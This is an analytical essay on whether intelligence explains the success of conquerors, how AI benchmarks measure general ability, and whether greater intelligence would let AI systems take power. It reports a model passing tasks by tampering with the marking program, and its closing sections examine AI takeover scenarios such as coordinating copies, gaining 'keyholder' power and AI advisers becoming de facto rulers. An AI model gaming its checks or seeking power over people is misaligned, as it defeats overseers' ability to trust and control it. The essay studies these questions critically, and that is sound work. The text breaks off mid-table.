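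The sociologist Charles Cooley made this objection in 1897, in *Genius, Fame and the Comparison of Races*. He argued that ability leads to fame only where people have the chance to develop and use it. A child who never learns to read is very unlikely to become a famous writer, whatever her inborn ability. Cooley also noted that great men come in clusters, such as the painters of Renaissance Florence, and that these clusters appear and disappear far too quickly for a people's inherited ability to have changed. Galton blamed the decline of Athens on immigration, emigration and a fashion for not marrying, but he had no measurements of ability from before and after the decline.

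A commenter in an online discussion of intelligence as an explanation used the Carthaginian general Hannibal to illustrate what evidence beyond victory itself might look like. Hannibal repeatedly beat larger Roman armies in Italy during the second of the three wars between Rome and Carthage (264–146 BC). Claiming that he won because he was smarter is circular if the only evidence is that he won. But suppose archaeologists found that Carthaginian schoolbooks for six-year-olds contained problems that Roman children solved at eight. Together with similar finds, this might show that Carthaginians were smarter on average, which could help explain Hannibal's victories.

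No such schoolbooks are known to have survived from Carthage. If they had, they would be independent evidence, because nobody would have written them to explain a battle. They would still leave a lot of doubt, since Carthaginian children might have started school earlier or had better teachers, and only rich children might have gone to school. A difference between averages would also be weak evidence about one general and his opponents.

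Victory in war can't show which of two peoples is more intelligent. A ranking based on victories would have put Carthage ahead of Rome after Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Cannae in 216 BC, but behind it after the Romans destroyed Carthage seventy years later. Similarly, Muslim armies from North Africa conquered most of Spain in a few years from 711, and eight centuries later Spanish armies were taking over Mexico. A rise in the Spaniards' intelligence is not a plausible explanation for this change.

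Evidence on how quickly people learned also fits badly with a ranking that puts Europeans on top. HistoryNet reports that the Japanese learned about European-style firearms from Portuguese castaways and soon built whole armies around the weapons. By 1600 they were fighting battles as sophisticated as any in the West. David Carballo, another of the historians in Dyck's review, compares Spain and central Mexico before they met and finds striking parallels in writing, markets, schooling, government and empire-building.

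Diamond calls racist explanations of conquest loathsome, and also wrong, because peoples who recently used stone tools learn to use industrial technology when they get the chance. In his view, geography explains why some peoples had guns and ships first, so we don't need a difference in intelligence to explain it.

Diamond's own impression, from decades of fieldwork in New Guinea, was that New Guineans were on average more intelligent than Europeans or Americans. He suggested that murder, war and the difficulty of finding food had favoured the intelligent there, while epidemics in crowded Europe had favoured people with resistant bodies. He also thought that Western children spent too much time watching television. His ranking isn't circular, since New Guineans had conquered nobody and he didn't infer their intelligence from conquest. But it rests on his impressions and a guess about evolution,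 and he would rightly demand much stronger evidence from someone who claimed the opposite.

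## What success at tasks shows about AI systems

Independent evidence of ability should be much easier to get for an AI system than for a general like Cortés. Researchers can run the system on the same task a thousand times, changing one thing at a time, and can give it thousands of other tasks, but nobody can rerun the conquest of Mexico with a different army. However, developers decide what a system learns, often with the tests in mind, so a high score may be better evidence of their preparations than of how the system would handle anything else.

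Most of the evidence comes from large language models. Developers train these programs to predict the next word in a text, then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers compare the models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers.

### Buying skill

François Chollet, then at Google, points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can get a high score on almost any task by building their own knowledge of it into the program. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests, but only because its author had worked out how to solve them and written the method into the code. Chollet thinks such a program is no more intelligent than a piece of paper with a proof written on it.

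Developers can also make a program skilled at a task by giving it many examples. A program could store millions of situations from a video game, with a good move for each. In a new situation, it would look up the most similar one and copy the move. With enough examples it would play very well, but it would be no better than before at learning a different game.

A real system called OpenAI Five had some of this weakness. It practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. But it could only play a version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found ways within days to beat it reliably.

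Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems have the same built-in knowledge and experience, the more intelligent one is the one that becomes more skilled across a range of tasks new to both. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge of cards and play twenty hands each of ten unfamiliar games. Program A then wins 60% of its games against a standard opponent, and program B wins 45%. A is more intelligent over those games. If B practises for a million hands and overtakes A, it has become more skilful but not more intelligent.

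This is close to the only sense of "intelligent" that Skinner accepted, which was "quick to learn". But it leaves out part of what people usually mean by the word, since a judge who took forty years to become wise is still wise. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all the everyday idea includes. Chollet doesn't claim to have found the one true definition, and he agrees that skill is the right thing to measure if we only want skill at a particular task. For example, a hospital that needs an accurate reading of an X-ray has no reason to care how many X-rays the program trained on.

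The definition is also hard to apply to large language models. To compare two of them fairly, we would have to hold their built-in knowledge and training fixed, but they were trained on a large part of the internet, and outsiders don't know exactly which part.

### Why chess was misleading

In 1973, the psychologist and AI pioneer Allen Newell listed what people use when they play chess: perception, memory, planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Deep Blue became champion with hardly any of these, though many researchers had expected that a machine would need them all. It searched through possible moves, using its engineers' rules for judging positions. Chollet says the engineers' knowledge carried over only to similar board games.

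Researchers had inferred general ability from skill at chess, which is reasonable when the player is a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it. Chollet argues that the abilities she used to learn it would have let her learn many other things. We can't infer the same about a machine that became good at chess in some other way.

The historian Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever a computer did something clever, critics said that it wasn't thinking. Chollet replies that the intelligence behind these successes was the programmers'. That seems right about Deep Blue. Still, critics should say in advance which result would change their minds. A critic who decides only after each success that it doesn't count is making the same mistake as the duke's biographer, who blamed every defeat on bad luck.

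Chollet proposed a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). They require only the kinds of knowledge he thinks people are born with, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be added. Each puzzle in the test is new to the system and its developers. This makes it harder to produce skill through training, though developers can still train a system on many similar puzzles.

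### One factor behind the benchmarks

It is easier to build a system that is skilled at one task than one that is skilled at hundreds. Researchers have therefore borrowed the psychologists' method, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, a single factor will account for much of the variation in their scores.

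Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, describes an early study from 2024, in which Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. They left open whether this factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning knowledge and skill that the models picked up in training. Krakauer did a similar analysis of 19 models on 5 benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, programming and two levels of mathematics. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models.

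Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, uses this pattern to rank models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one number, which it compares to an IQ score. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. A very specialised model can score low even if it excels in its field, much as Deep Blue does on Legg and Hutter's measure. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch looked for separate factors in the data behind the index.

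| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation that the largest factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About half |

These percentages are mostly higher than the 40–60% that is typical of human mental tests, but they depend on the number of benchmarks. If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation, $r$, and there are $k$ benchmarks, the largest component accounts for this share of the variation:

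$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

With a correlation of 0.5 between benchmarks, the share is 60% for five benchmarks and 51% for forty. Five unrelated benchmarks would still give 20%. So part of the gap between Krakauer's 90% and Epoch's half comes from the number of benchmarks each used.

Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. A 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, cited in the *ADELE technical blog*, found three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one general factor, but it did not fully account for the models' scores. For example, among models with the same general ability, those that did better on a test of common sense tended to do worse on a test of factual accuracy.

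Epoch's second factor was small and had borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch's explanation is that Anthropic had concentrated on making models that write software and carry out tasks, and that this work didn't make them exceptional at mathematics.

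### Where the general factor could come from

In what Epoch calls the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities, and developers must work on each of them, which they do because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, just as one *g* or thousands of Thomson's bonds can produce the same correlations in people.

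Mixing old and new models also makes benchmarks look more closely related than they are. Suppose ten old models average 20% in both mathematics and history, and ten new ones average 80% in both. If the two scores are unrelated within each group, and each has a standard deviation of 10 points there, they will still correlate at 0.9 across all twenty models.

In *benchmark correlations*, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks. Epoch warns that some of its data range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Nearly any benchmark would rank those two models in the same order.

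Krakauer tried to remove this effect by comparing each model's scores with the scores its release date would predict. The largest component then accounted for 77% of the variation, down from 90%. So newer models being better at everything can't be the whole explanation, although nineteen models are too few to make the exact figure reliable. He also found that the factor was weaker, at 64%, after companies began to release models that reason at length before answering. That result comes from only four models, and he treats it as provisional.

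Model size is another likely cause. Kearns (2026) analysed a public leaderboard in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* and argues that the dominant factor in such data seems to be a proxy for model size. Kearns built a statistical model that treats size and ability as separate, with size influencing ability and ability influencing scores. It fitted the data better than the usual factor model. It also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the original data more accurately than a method based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a language model's performance to its size.

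Even if the factor reflects size, models might still have general ability. A larger model may be better at working things out, and size would then be the source of that ability. But companies that can afford huge models can also afford more and better data for every task that customers care about, so large models could score well on all of those tasks even if size contributed little. To separate these causes, researchers would have to vary a model's size while keeping its training the same, and see whether larger versions did better at tasks nobody had prepared them for.

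Shared data could produce the pattern too. Krakauer notes that models learn from overlapping text from the internet. If a company filters out more low-quality text, its model may get better at both law and chemistry simply because it was trained on better pages about each. Developers also work to raise their models' scores on well-known benchmarks, whereas psychologists assume that people have not practised for an intelligence test.

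For these reasons, a general factor in AI benchmarks need not be the human *g*. Human *g* summarises how members of one species differ, while the AI factor summarises differences among a series of products, each designed to improve on the last. We can be fairly sure that a person who answers doctoral-level science questions can do many simpler things, but we can't be as sure of this for a model. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human*, a post on LessWrong, calls it "arguably quite objectionable" to put people and models on a single scale, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models.

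Epoch suggests testing for a deep general ability with a benchmark that measures something unusual and that models haven't been trained on. If scores on it correlated with the general factor, that would be evidence of an ability that goes beyond what developers had trained for. But nobody outside the companies knows what a model was trained on, so outsiders can't tell what would be unusual for it.

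### Pinker, Constantin and Aaronson

In 2022, two well-known academics argued over whether general intelligence is a useful idea for AI at all. Steven Pinker is a psychologist at Harvard, and Scott Aaronson is a computer scientist who was about to spend a year at OpenAI. Aaronson (2022) published the first exchange as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*

Pinker thought that most descriptions of artificial general intelligence were either circular, such as "smarter than humans in every way", or mystical. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Whether a basketball tactic is clever, for example, depends on the rules and on whether you want to win or lose. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, so we should expect better and better gadgets rather than a machine that is good at everything.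 He also questioned why anyone would care whether the best program for driving a car was good at babysitting.

Aaronson admitted that he couldn't define superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond any person's, but he thought he could describe a clear case of it. His example was a computer that simulates Einstein's brain at a thousand times its normal speed. He said that if it had the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Together with fast simulations of other great minds, it would soon dominate intellectual life. Aaronson argued that this would plainly count as superintelligence, so whether anybody can build it is a question for engineers rather than philosophers.

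Pinker replied that Einstein was not brilliant in many fields. In the early 1950s, for example, Einstein thought that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself. Pinker added that a faster Einstein would still have to wait for experiments, and that there are so many possible theories that searching them a thousand times faster would hardly help. Aaronson answered that his simulated Einstein already had the real Einstein's talent for picking out promising theories, as well as the extra speed.

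Einstein's career gives Pinker some support. *Einstein-Years*, a physicist's blog post about the debate, notes that Einstein spent decades on a unified theory and made no useful progress, as far as its author knows. The author thinks this happened because the problems that suited Einstein's background and interests eventually ran out, not because he got old. A thousand more years of Einstein might therefore have produced much less than Aaronson imagined. But the author thinks Aaronson's argument works if the computer simulates a whole community of scientists, with new members joining as the problems change.

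In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson reports that the writer Sarah Constantin then challenged Pinker by citing his own defense of *g* as a valid measure of differences among people. She added that *g* correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the brain's cortex, and asked why, if *g* measures something real, a machine couldn't have much more of it than any person has had.

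Pinker stood by *g* but called it "completely irrelevant to AI". He compared it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a better engine may also tend to have a better sound system, but we can't learn how engines work from the rating or design a supercar by imagining a rating of a million. He added that if superintelligence just meant a very high score on IQ tests, computers had achieved it by the 1970s, since a few lines of code can remember a string of digits far better than any person.

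Pinker is right that we can't use a correlation among people to predict what a machine would do. Software can improve on one test without improving on any of the others, so its scores need not show the correlation that made *g* useful. Hanania, a writer who later discussed AI with Pinker, suspected that the long fight over *g* had led people to imagine that animals, humans and machines all fall on a single scale of intelligence.

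Machines may still be able to do a very wide range of tasks well. Aaronson asked Pinker to imagine someone in the nineteenth century who hears about a device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books and doing calculations, and objects that no single power could do all of that. Computers now do all of it. But programmers had to write separate software for each use, so a computer is general in the way that models would be in Epoch's contingent world.

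Pinker expected AI to consist of separate gadgets, but that expectation has not held up well so far. Epoch AI describes the field as dominated by models that at least try to do everything. It is still unclear whether they do so with one ability or many, but Aaronson's broader point holds in either case. A machine that did every important intellectual task better than people would deserve to be called superintelligent, even if it had no single quantity of intelligence.

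### Had the model seen the answers?

A high benchmark score has possible explanations other than general intelligence, and an obvious one is that the model had already seen the problems. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, contains 500 real bugs from public software projects. A model has to fix each bug, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. The original fixes are on the internet, where AI developers collect training data.

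In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or roughly a sixth of the benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

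The two faults skew scores in opposite directions, because a model gets credit for a repair it only remembers but may get none for a correct repair that differs from the original. Both faults can also affect the same test. If the test accepts only the original programmer's repair, a model that remembers that repair will score higher than one that solves the problem itself.

Researchers can test whether a model has memorized answers by writing new problems of the same kind and difficulty. If the model scores 80% on the old problems and 50% on the new ones, memorization probably accounts for much of the difference. A model that does equally well on both has some real skill at programming, though it may have gained that skill by training on millions of practice problems.

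### The model or the software around it?

People usually run a model inside other software, called a harness, which passes it information, carries out its actions and may help it keep track of what has happened. A better harness can raise the score without any change to the model.

One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a descendant of Chollet's puzzles in which the player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by exploring them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model.

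The model was the same both times, so the extra 37 points can't be due to a more intelligent model, but they might be due to a more capable combination of model and software. As with Lee and the officers he had chosen, the problem is where to draw the line between the agent and its environment. A person who solves a long puzzle with pencil and paper has still solved it, and the same seems true of a model whose harness only stores notes. But if the harness contained hints about the games, the programmers would deserve part of the credit.

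To compare two models, we should use the same harness for both, and the foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. That score is striking in itself, because no leading model had reached even 1% when the test came out in March. But a company that wants to know what it can get done will care more about the best combination of model and software it can buy.

### Did the model cheat?

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes successfully half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks, and METR didn't consider the figures robust.

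Cheating makes such a measure uncertain. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It solves 50 honestly, passes 20 by tampering with the program that marks them, and fails the other 30. The model scores 70% if we count the cheating as success, 50% if we count it as failure, and 62.5% if we leave out those 20 tasks.

None of these scores is necessarily what the model would have gotten without cheating. It might have solved some of the 20 tasks honestly, in which case 50% is too low. But if it cheated mostly on tasks that were too hard for it, leaving those tasks out makes it look better than it is. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the tasks again, whereas historians can't rerun a conquest.

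Cheating can also take ability, since a model may need considerable programming skill to find a flaw in the marking program. That skill may be worth knowing about, but it isn't the one the task was meant to measure.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Memory is a much weaker explanation when a model solves a problem that no person had solved before. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

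If a model's proof settles an open question, the model can't have copied the answer from its training data unless experts had missed a published answer, which is unlikely. Faulty grading is also less of a worry, because Lean, a program that checks proofs, rejects any proof with a missing step. Mathematicians still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove, and that the result is new and interesting.

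We would also like to know how many problems the model tried. We can't work out how often it failed from a list of its successes, just as we can't work out how common skill is from a list of famous generals. But luck is a poor explanation for a long, correct proof. Even if the model failed at a thousand other problems, it had some way of finding this proof among a vast number of useless arguments.

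These results are strong evidence of mathematical ability, but weaker evidence that the ability is general. Developers can give a model a great deal of mathematical skill through extensive training, because a computer can check the answers and the model can practise on millions of problems without a human teacher. The model may also have combined familiar methods in a new way. Human mathematicians often do this and we call them intelligent, but they learned those methods from far fewer examples.

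### When the explanation works

Suppose that model A solves a new engineering problem, model B doesn't, and somebody says that A succeeded because it is more generally intelligent. The two models' performance in law, medicine and chess could provide independent evidence for or against this explanation. An overall index that already includes engineering would not be independent. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index has a median correlation of 0.90 with its benchmarks, but Epoch AI notes that this is expected because the index is calculated from those benchmarks.

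We would then need to give both models the same harness and computing time, make sure neither had seen the problem, and read the records of their work for signs of cheating. Finally, we would write down a prediction that A will also do better at something quite different, such as planning a school timetable or learning an invented language. If it does, we have good reason to say that A solved the engineering problem partly because it has more general ability. We can say this without knowing whether one mechanism or many separate skills produced that ability.

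This alone doesn't show that A is more intelligent in Chollet's sense, because A may just have had more training in everything. Researchers can settle the question for small models they train themselves by giving each one the same data and comparing how quickly it learns something new. For the leading commercial models, only the developers have the information needed to make that comparison.

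## Whether intelligence would give AI systems power

Suppose developers build AI systems with far more general intelligence than any person, whether it comes from one ability or many. People who think such systems could take control of the world usually reason roughly as follows:

1. Greater general intelligence has brought dominance before.
2. AI systems may come to exceed people in general intelligence by a wide margin.
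3. Intelligence still brings dominance at that margin.
4. So these AI systems could take power.

The best historical evidence that intelligence gives power is that humans dominate other animals, although accumulated knowledge explains much of this. The Spanish conquests add little evidence, because we have no independent evidence that the winners were more intelligent than the losers. Among people, intelligence correlates only weakly with leadership, at about 0.27.

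Rapid progress on benchmarks makes it plausible that AI could surpass people by a wide margin, though scores can mislead. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend this possibility in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Lawfare's summary, they argue that companies could automate AI research and that no law of physics prevents silicon minds from surpassing biological ones. They are right about the physics, but that doesn't establish how much better than people a machine could be at any particular task. *The Power of Intelligence*, a forum post with the same title as Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, questions the common assumption that there is "ample headroom" above humans in almost every field.

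The argument concludes only that AI systems *could* take power. A very intelligent system that answered questions and pursued no goals of its own would have no reason to try. According to *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith therefore focuses on systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power today, such as research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. Naming these tasks is an improvement on "general intelligence" because researchers can test a system on each of them.

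### Could a dog command an army?

The claim that intelligence still brings dominance when the gap in intelligence is wide is the hardest to check, since nobody has met anything much more intelligent than a human. In the comments on *The Futility of Intelligence*, XiXiDu argued that even among people, very high IQ doesn't correlate with power. Scott Alexander replied that people differ too little in intelligence for this to be strong evidence. He argued that a dog would make a terrible general, even if someone tried to teach it strategy, and that a chimpanzee or a five-year-old would also be bad at the job. Humans didn't evolve a separate faculty for submarine warfare, so Alexander credits our advantage over dogs to general intelligence. He expects the relationship that holds up to an IQ of 100 to continue above it.

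The formula for restricted range shows how much this could matter. If intelligence and leadership correlate at 0.27 among people, the formula gives a correlation of 0.94 in a population where intelligence varies ten times as much. So a weak link among humans is compatible with a very strong one across humans, dogs and machines. But the formula assumes a linear relationship, in which each extra point of intelligence is worth as much as the last, and Alexander's opponents doubt this.

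Comparing Alexander with a dog is a doubtful guide to how much power intelligence would give an AI system, because a dog can't speak and so couldn't give an order even if it had a brilliant plan. Gaining language may bring an enormous increase in power, and a later step of the same size may bring much less. Alexander also had access to what other humans had made, while the dog has only what other dogs have made, so the comparison is between a civilisation and a pack of dogs. An AI system's human opponents would also have libraries and factories.

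XiXiDu replied that humans are Turing complete, meaning that a person with enough time and paper could carry out any computation that a computer can. An AI might be faster and less biased, but he didn't think it would be to us as we are to dogs. Another commenter answered that speed alone could be decisive. A mind that ran a billion times as fast as a person's would do about 32 years of thinking every second. That would be an overwhelming advantage in mathematics, but a smaller one in a campaign that depends on waiting for ships to arrive or allies to decide.

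### Checkers and perfect play

A commenter called JenniferRM gave a different reason for doubt. In 2007, computer scientists solved checkers by finding a strategy that guarantees at least a draw from the opening position, however intelligent the opponent. JenniferRM suggested that dealing with the world might be similar. There might be a finite list of fairly ordinary knowledge and skills, and once someone had mastered it, more intelligence would add nothing. She noted that bright people sometimes master a profession, get bored and switch to another, which she took as a hint that humans may already be fairly close to this point.

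Even if perfect play exists, people may be far from it. Chess also has a best strategy for each side, but nobody knows it, and computers now beat every human player. The real world is less fixed than a board game. In war, unlike in checkers, a side can invent a new piece, such as the tank. If players can keep changing the game, there may be no final strategy to learn.

Even if there were a low limit on what intelligence can achieve in the world, that limit might not protect us. JenniferRM worried that programs for acting in the world might not be very hard to build. They could beat people just by making fewer mistakes, because humans execute their plans badly and have to teach the basics again to every generation.

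### Finding the ceiling

Researchers can find out which fields are like checkers by testing whether extra ability still improves results at the top. If a chess program regularly beats an identical copy when given twice as long to think, there is still room to play chess better. Extra thinking time doesn't help at noughts and crosses, because any careful child can already force a draw.

In some fields, chance sets the limit. Suppose that the available evidence gives a candidate a probability $p$ of winning an election, and a forecaster says $f$. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so a lower score is better. The forecaster's expected score is:

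$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

If $p$ is 0.7, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, and a forecaster who says 0.6 expects 0.22. More intelligence can't improve the second forecaster's expected score by more than 0.01 on the same evidence.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that trained forecasters are already close to this limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander objected that humans did not evolve to make accurate forecasts, so we have no reason to think that they have reached the best possible accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends not only on biology but also on training and tools, which can improve.

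They also accept that the limit moves when better data become available. A more intelligent forecaster might find evidence that everyone else had missed. If that evidence put the candidate's chance at 95%, the forecaster's expected score would fall to about 0.05. A forecasting tournament could test this by giving AI systems and human teams the same information and then letting both look for more.

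A small advantage can still matter a great deal in a contest with many rounds. A player with a 55% chance of winning each round has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 rounds. But if one defeat ends the contest, the player may lose before this advantage adds up.

### Authority and the keys to power

Intelligence might also fail to bring power because power depends mostly on other people. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled us, because they isolate and reward strategic reasoning by design. In his view, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the legitimacy of the American government, which gives him authority. Patel doesn't deny that an AI could seek power or have Trump's skills. But developers are making systems more capable mainly by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, and he doubts that skill at these tasks has much to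 do with power.

*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* calls power that comes with a person's position "keyholder" power. In *The Lord of the Rings*, Aragorn becomes king mainly because he is the rightful heir, whereas the wizard Gandalf is powerful because of what he knows. "Privilege escalation" is a computer security term for obtaining access rights that nobody gave you. An AI system would start without any authority of its own, so Patel's argument depends on how hard it is for a clever outsider to gain keyholder power. People born without authority do sometimes gain it, as Stalin, a cobbler's son, did.

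Very high intelligence can even be a handicap. *Pfeffer on the limitations of intelligence as a path to power* (2024) quotes the management scholar Jeffrey Pfeffer, who says that exceptionally smart people often think they can do everything better alone, so they leave potential allies uninformed. JenniferRM suspected that men with IQs above about 135 tend to become isolated because few people around them understand what seems obvious to them. Another commenter pointed out that income keeps rising with IQ up to the top of the scale. Loneliness and arrogance are human problems that an AI system need not have.

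Patel thinks that intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals, and therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways. Patel considers this more likely than one AI outthinking the world. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain became powerful partly because it had many people like him. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that IQ is only modestly related to income among individuals but strongly related to success among nations. The national figures are weak evidence that higher IQ makes nations successful, because rich countries can afford better schools and health care, which raise test scores.

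### Thousands of copies

One reader of Patel's essay replied that an AI system could be a group. If developers can run one copy, they can run thousands, all nearly identical and perhaps all pursuing the same goal. Humans have to combine the talents of different people, such as a physicist who understands technology and a politician who understands voters, and get them to cooperate. The reader thought that one AI system could have both kinds of understanding, and that its copies would already share a goal.

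There could be a large number of AI systems. For example, if a company had enough chips to run 100,000 copies of one, each as good and as fast as an ordinary employee, the copies could work 168 hours a week instead of 40 because they don't sleep. Together they would do the work of 420,000 people. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that even AI systems no more capable than humans could defeat us if they quickly came to rival humanity in population and resources.

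If that happened, the copies would win because of their numbers, as a large army beats a small one, and not because of greater intelligence. They would also need chips and electricity, which people would own, at least at first. Being nearly identical could be a weakness as well as a strength, since a trick that fools one copy will probably fool most of them.

Agreement among copies also doesn't give them authority over anyone else. A hundred thousand copies might run a company very well, but they would still need customers to pay them and courts to enforce their contracts. Patel's argument is therefore much stronger as an explanation of why an AI system would need human cooperation than as evidence that it couldn't get any.

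### Capability and power

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Patel and suggest that the word "intelligence" has confused the whole debate. They propose splitting intelligence into two concepts, capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), and define power as the ability to change one's environment. A system could become much more capable while people and organisations kept most of the power.

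The distinction also affects whom we should compare AI systems with. People have become far more powerful over the centuries by making better tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools. They would compare an AI system with people who use AI, since those people also gain from every improvement in AI.

They emphasise that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, where better technical designs can't remove them. Improving a program's design doesn't give it the right to sign contracts or the password to a bank. For this reason, they don't expect AI systems that improve their own design to become superintelligent.

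This is a good objection to the idea that a machine could use its intelligence to take over the world without anyone's help. But external limits work only while people keep them in place. A company that gives its AI system the bank password to save time has removed a limit without making the system more intelligent. Including AI among our tools may not help for long either. In chess, a strong player with a computer could once beat the computer alone, but a human can now add very little to the best programs. If the same happened in war or business, leaders who followed their AI system's advice would beat leaders who overruled it, and the leaders' control could become a formality.

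In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales asks what would have to be true for AI systems' gain in power to disempower humans. The answer depends partly on the difference between power *to* do things and power *over* others. An AI system that learns to cure cancer has more power to do things, but that alone doesn't give it power over patients. It would have power over them if they had nowhere else to go and it could refuse to treat them.

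### Yudkowsky and Soares on the Aztecs

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare people facing a superintelligence with the Aztecs facing Spanish invaders. The comparison is relevant to the chapter "We'd Lose", which, according to the book's *Resources for Chapter 6*, also discusses how an AI could threaten anyone while stuck inside a computer and how long it would take to develop a decisive technological advantage.

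The Aztecs had never heard of guns or warhorses, so they couldn't have predicted how the Spaniards would fight. We might likewise fail to predict what a superintelligence would do, for the same reason that Yudkowsky can't predict Kasparov's chess moves. But surprise didn't decide the war, since the Aztecs drove Cortés out after they had seen his weapons.

The comparison shows at most the value of better technology, not greater intelligence. An AI system would still have to get a technological lead.

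Yudkowsky and Soares base their book's argument on a definition of intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. Some reviewers object to this definition. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that it merges understanding and acting into one concept. A meteorologist, for example, may predict a hurricane perfectly without being able to move it. Like the definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, this one is not evidence that a machine good at predicting would also be good at steering.

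Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* makes a similar point about economic growth. Humanity already has more brainpower than ever, and growth depends on building physical objects. A machine may design a better mousetrap, but someone has to make it. The need for physical production probably matters more for how fast an AI system could gain power than for whether it could, because the system could pay or persuade people to build things.

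A commenter at Understanding AI thinks that Yudkowsky has long overestimated what intelligence can do by itself. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. Even if it did, those frames couldn't show that Einstein was right and Newton wrong, because the two theories predict almost exactly the same motion for an apple. An intelligent system can think of hypotheses, but to choose between them it may need evidence that only a telescope can provide.

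Other critics find the book's case thin. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, says the book is full of examples that don't quite make sense and premises it doesn't fully explain. The philosopher Will MacAskill, whose review CPAML quotes, thinks it relies on a weak analogy with evolution and assumes, without saying so, a sudden jump in AI progress. A sudden jump would matter because people would have little time to learn how a system behaves before it became dangerous, just as the Inca had little time to learn how Pizarro would behave.

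### From the conquistadors to AI

The advantage Kokotajlo describes is smaller than the one Yudkowsky and Soares imagine. He concludes that an AI system could take over without godlike technology or the ability to talk anyone into anything. It might only need to be about as cunning and experienced, relative to its opponents, as Cortés was relative to his. Kokotajlo also suggests picturing people with AI advisers fighting other people, instead of robots fighting humans. In this scenario, the side with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers have somehow become the real rulers.

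The conquistadors had several advantages, and an AI system would share only some of them.

| Advantage | Would an AI system have it? |
|---|---|
| Experience of similar campaigns | Not at first hand, though it could have read about many of them |
| Local allies | Possibly, if some people wanted its help against their rivals |
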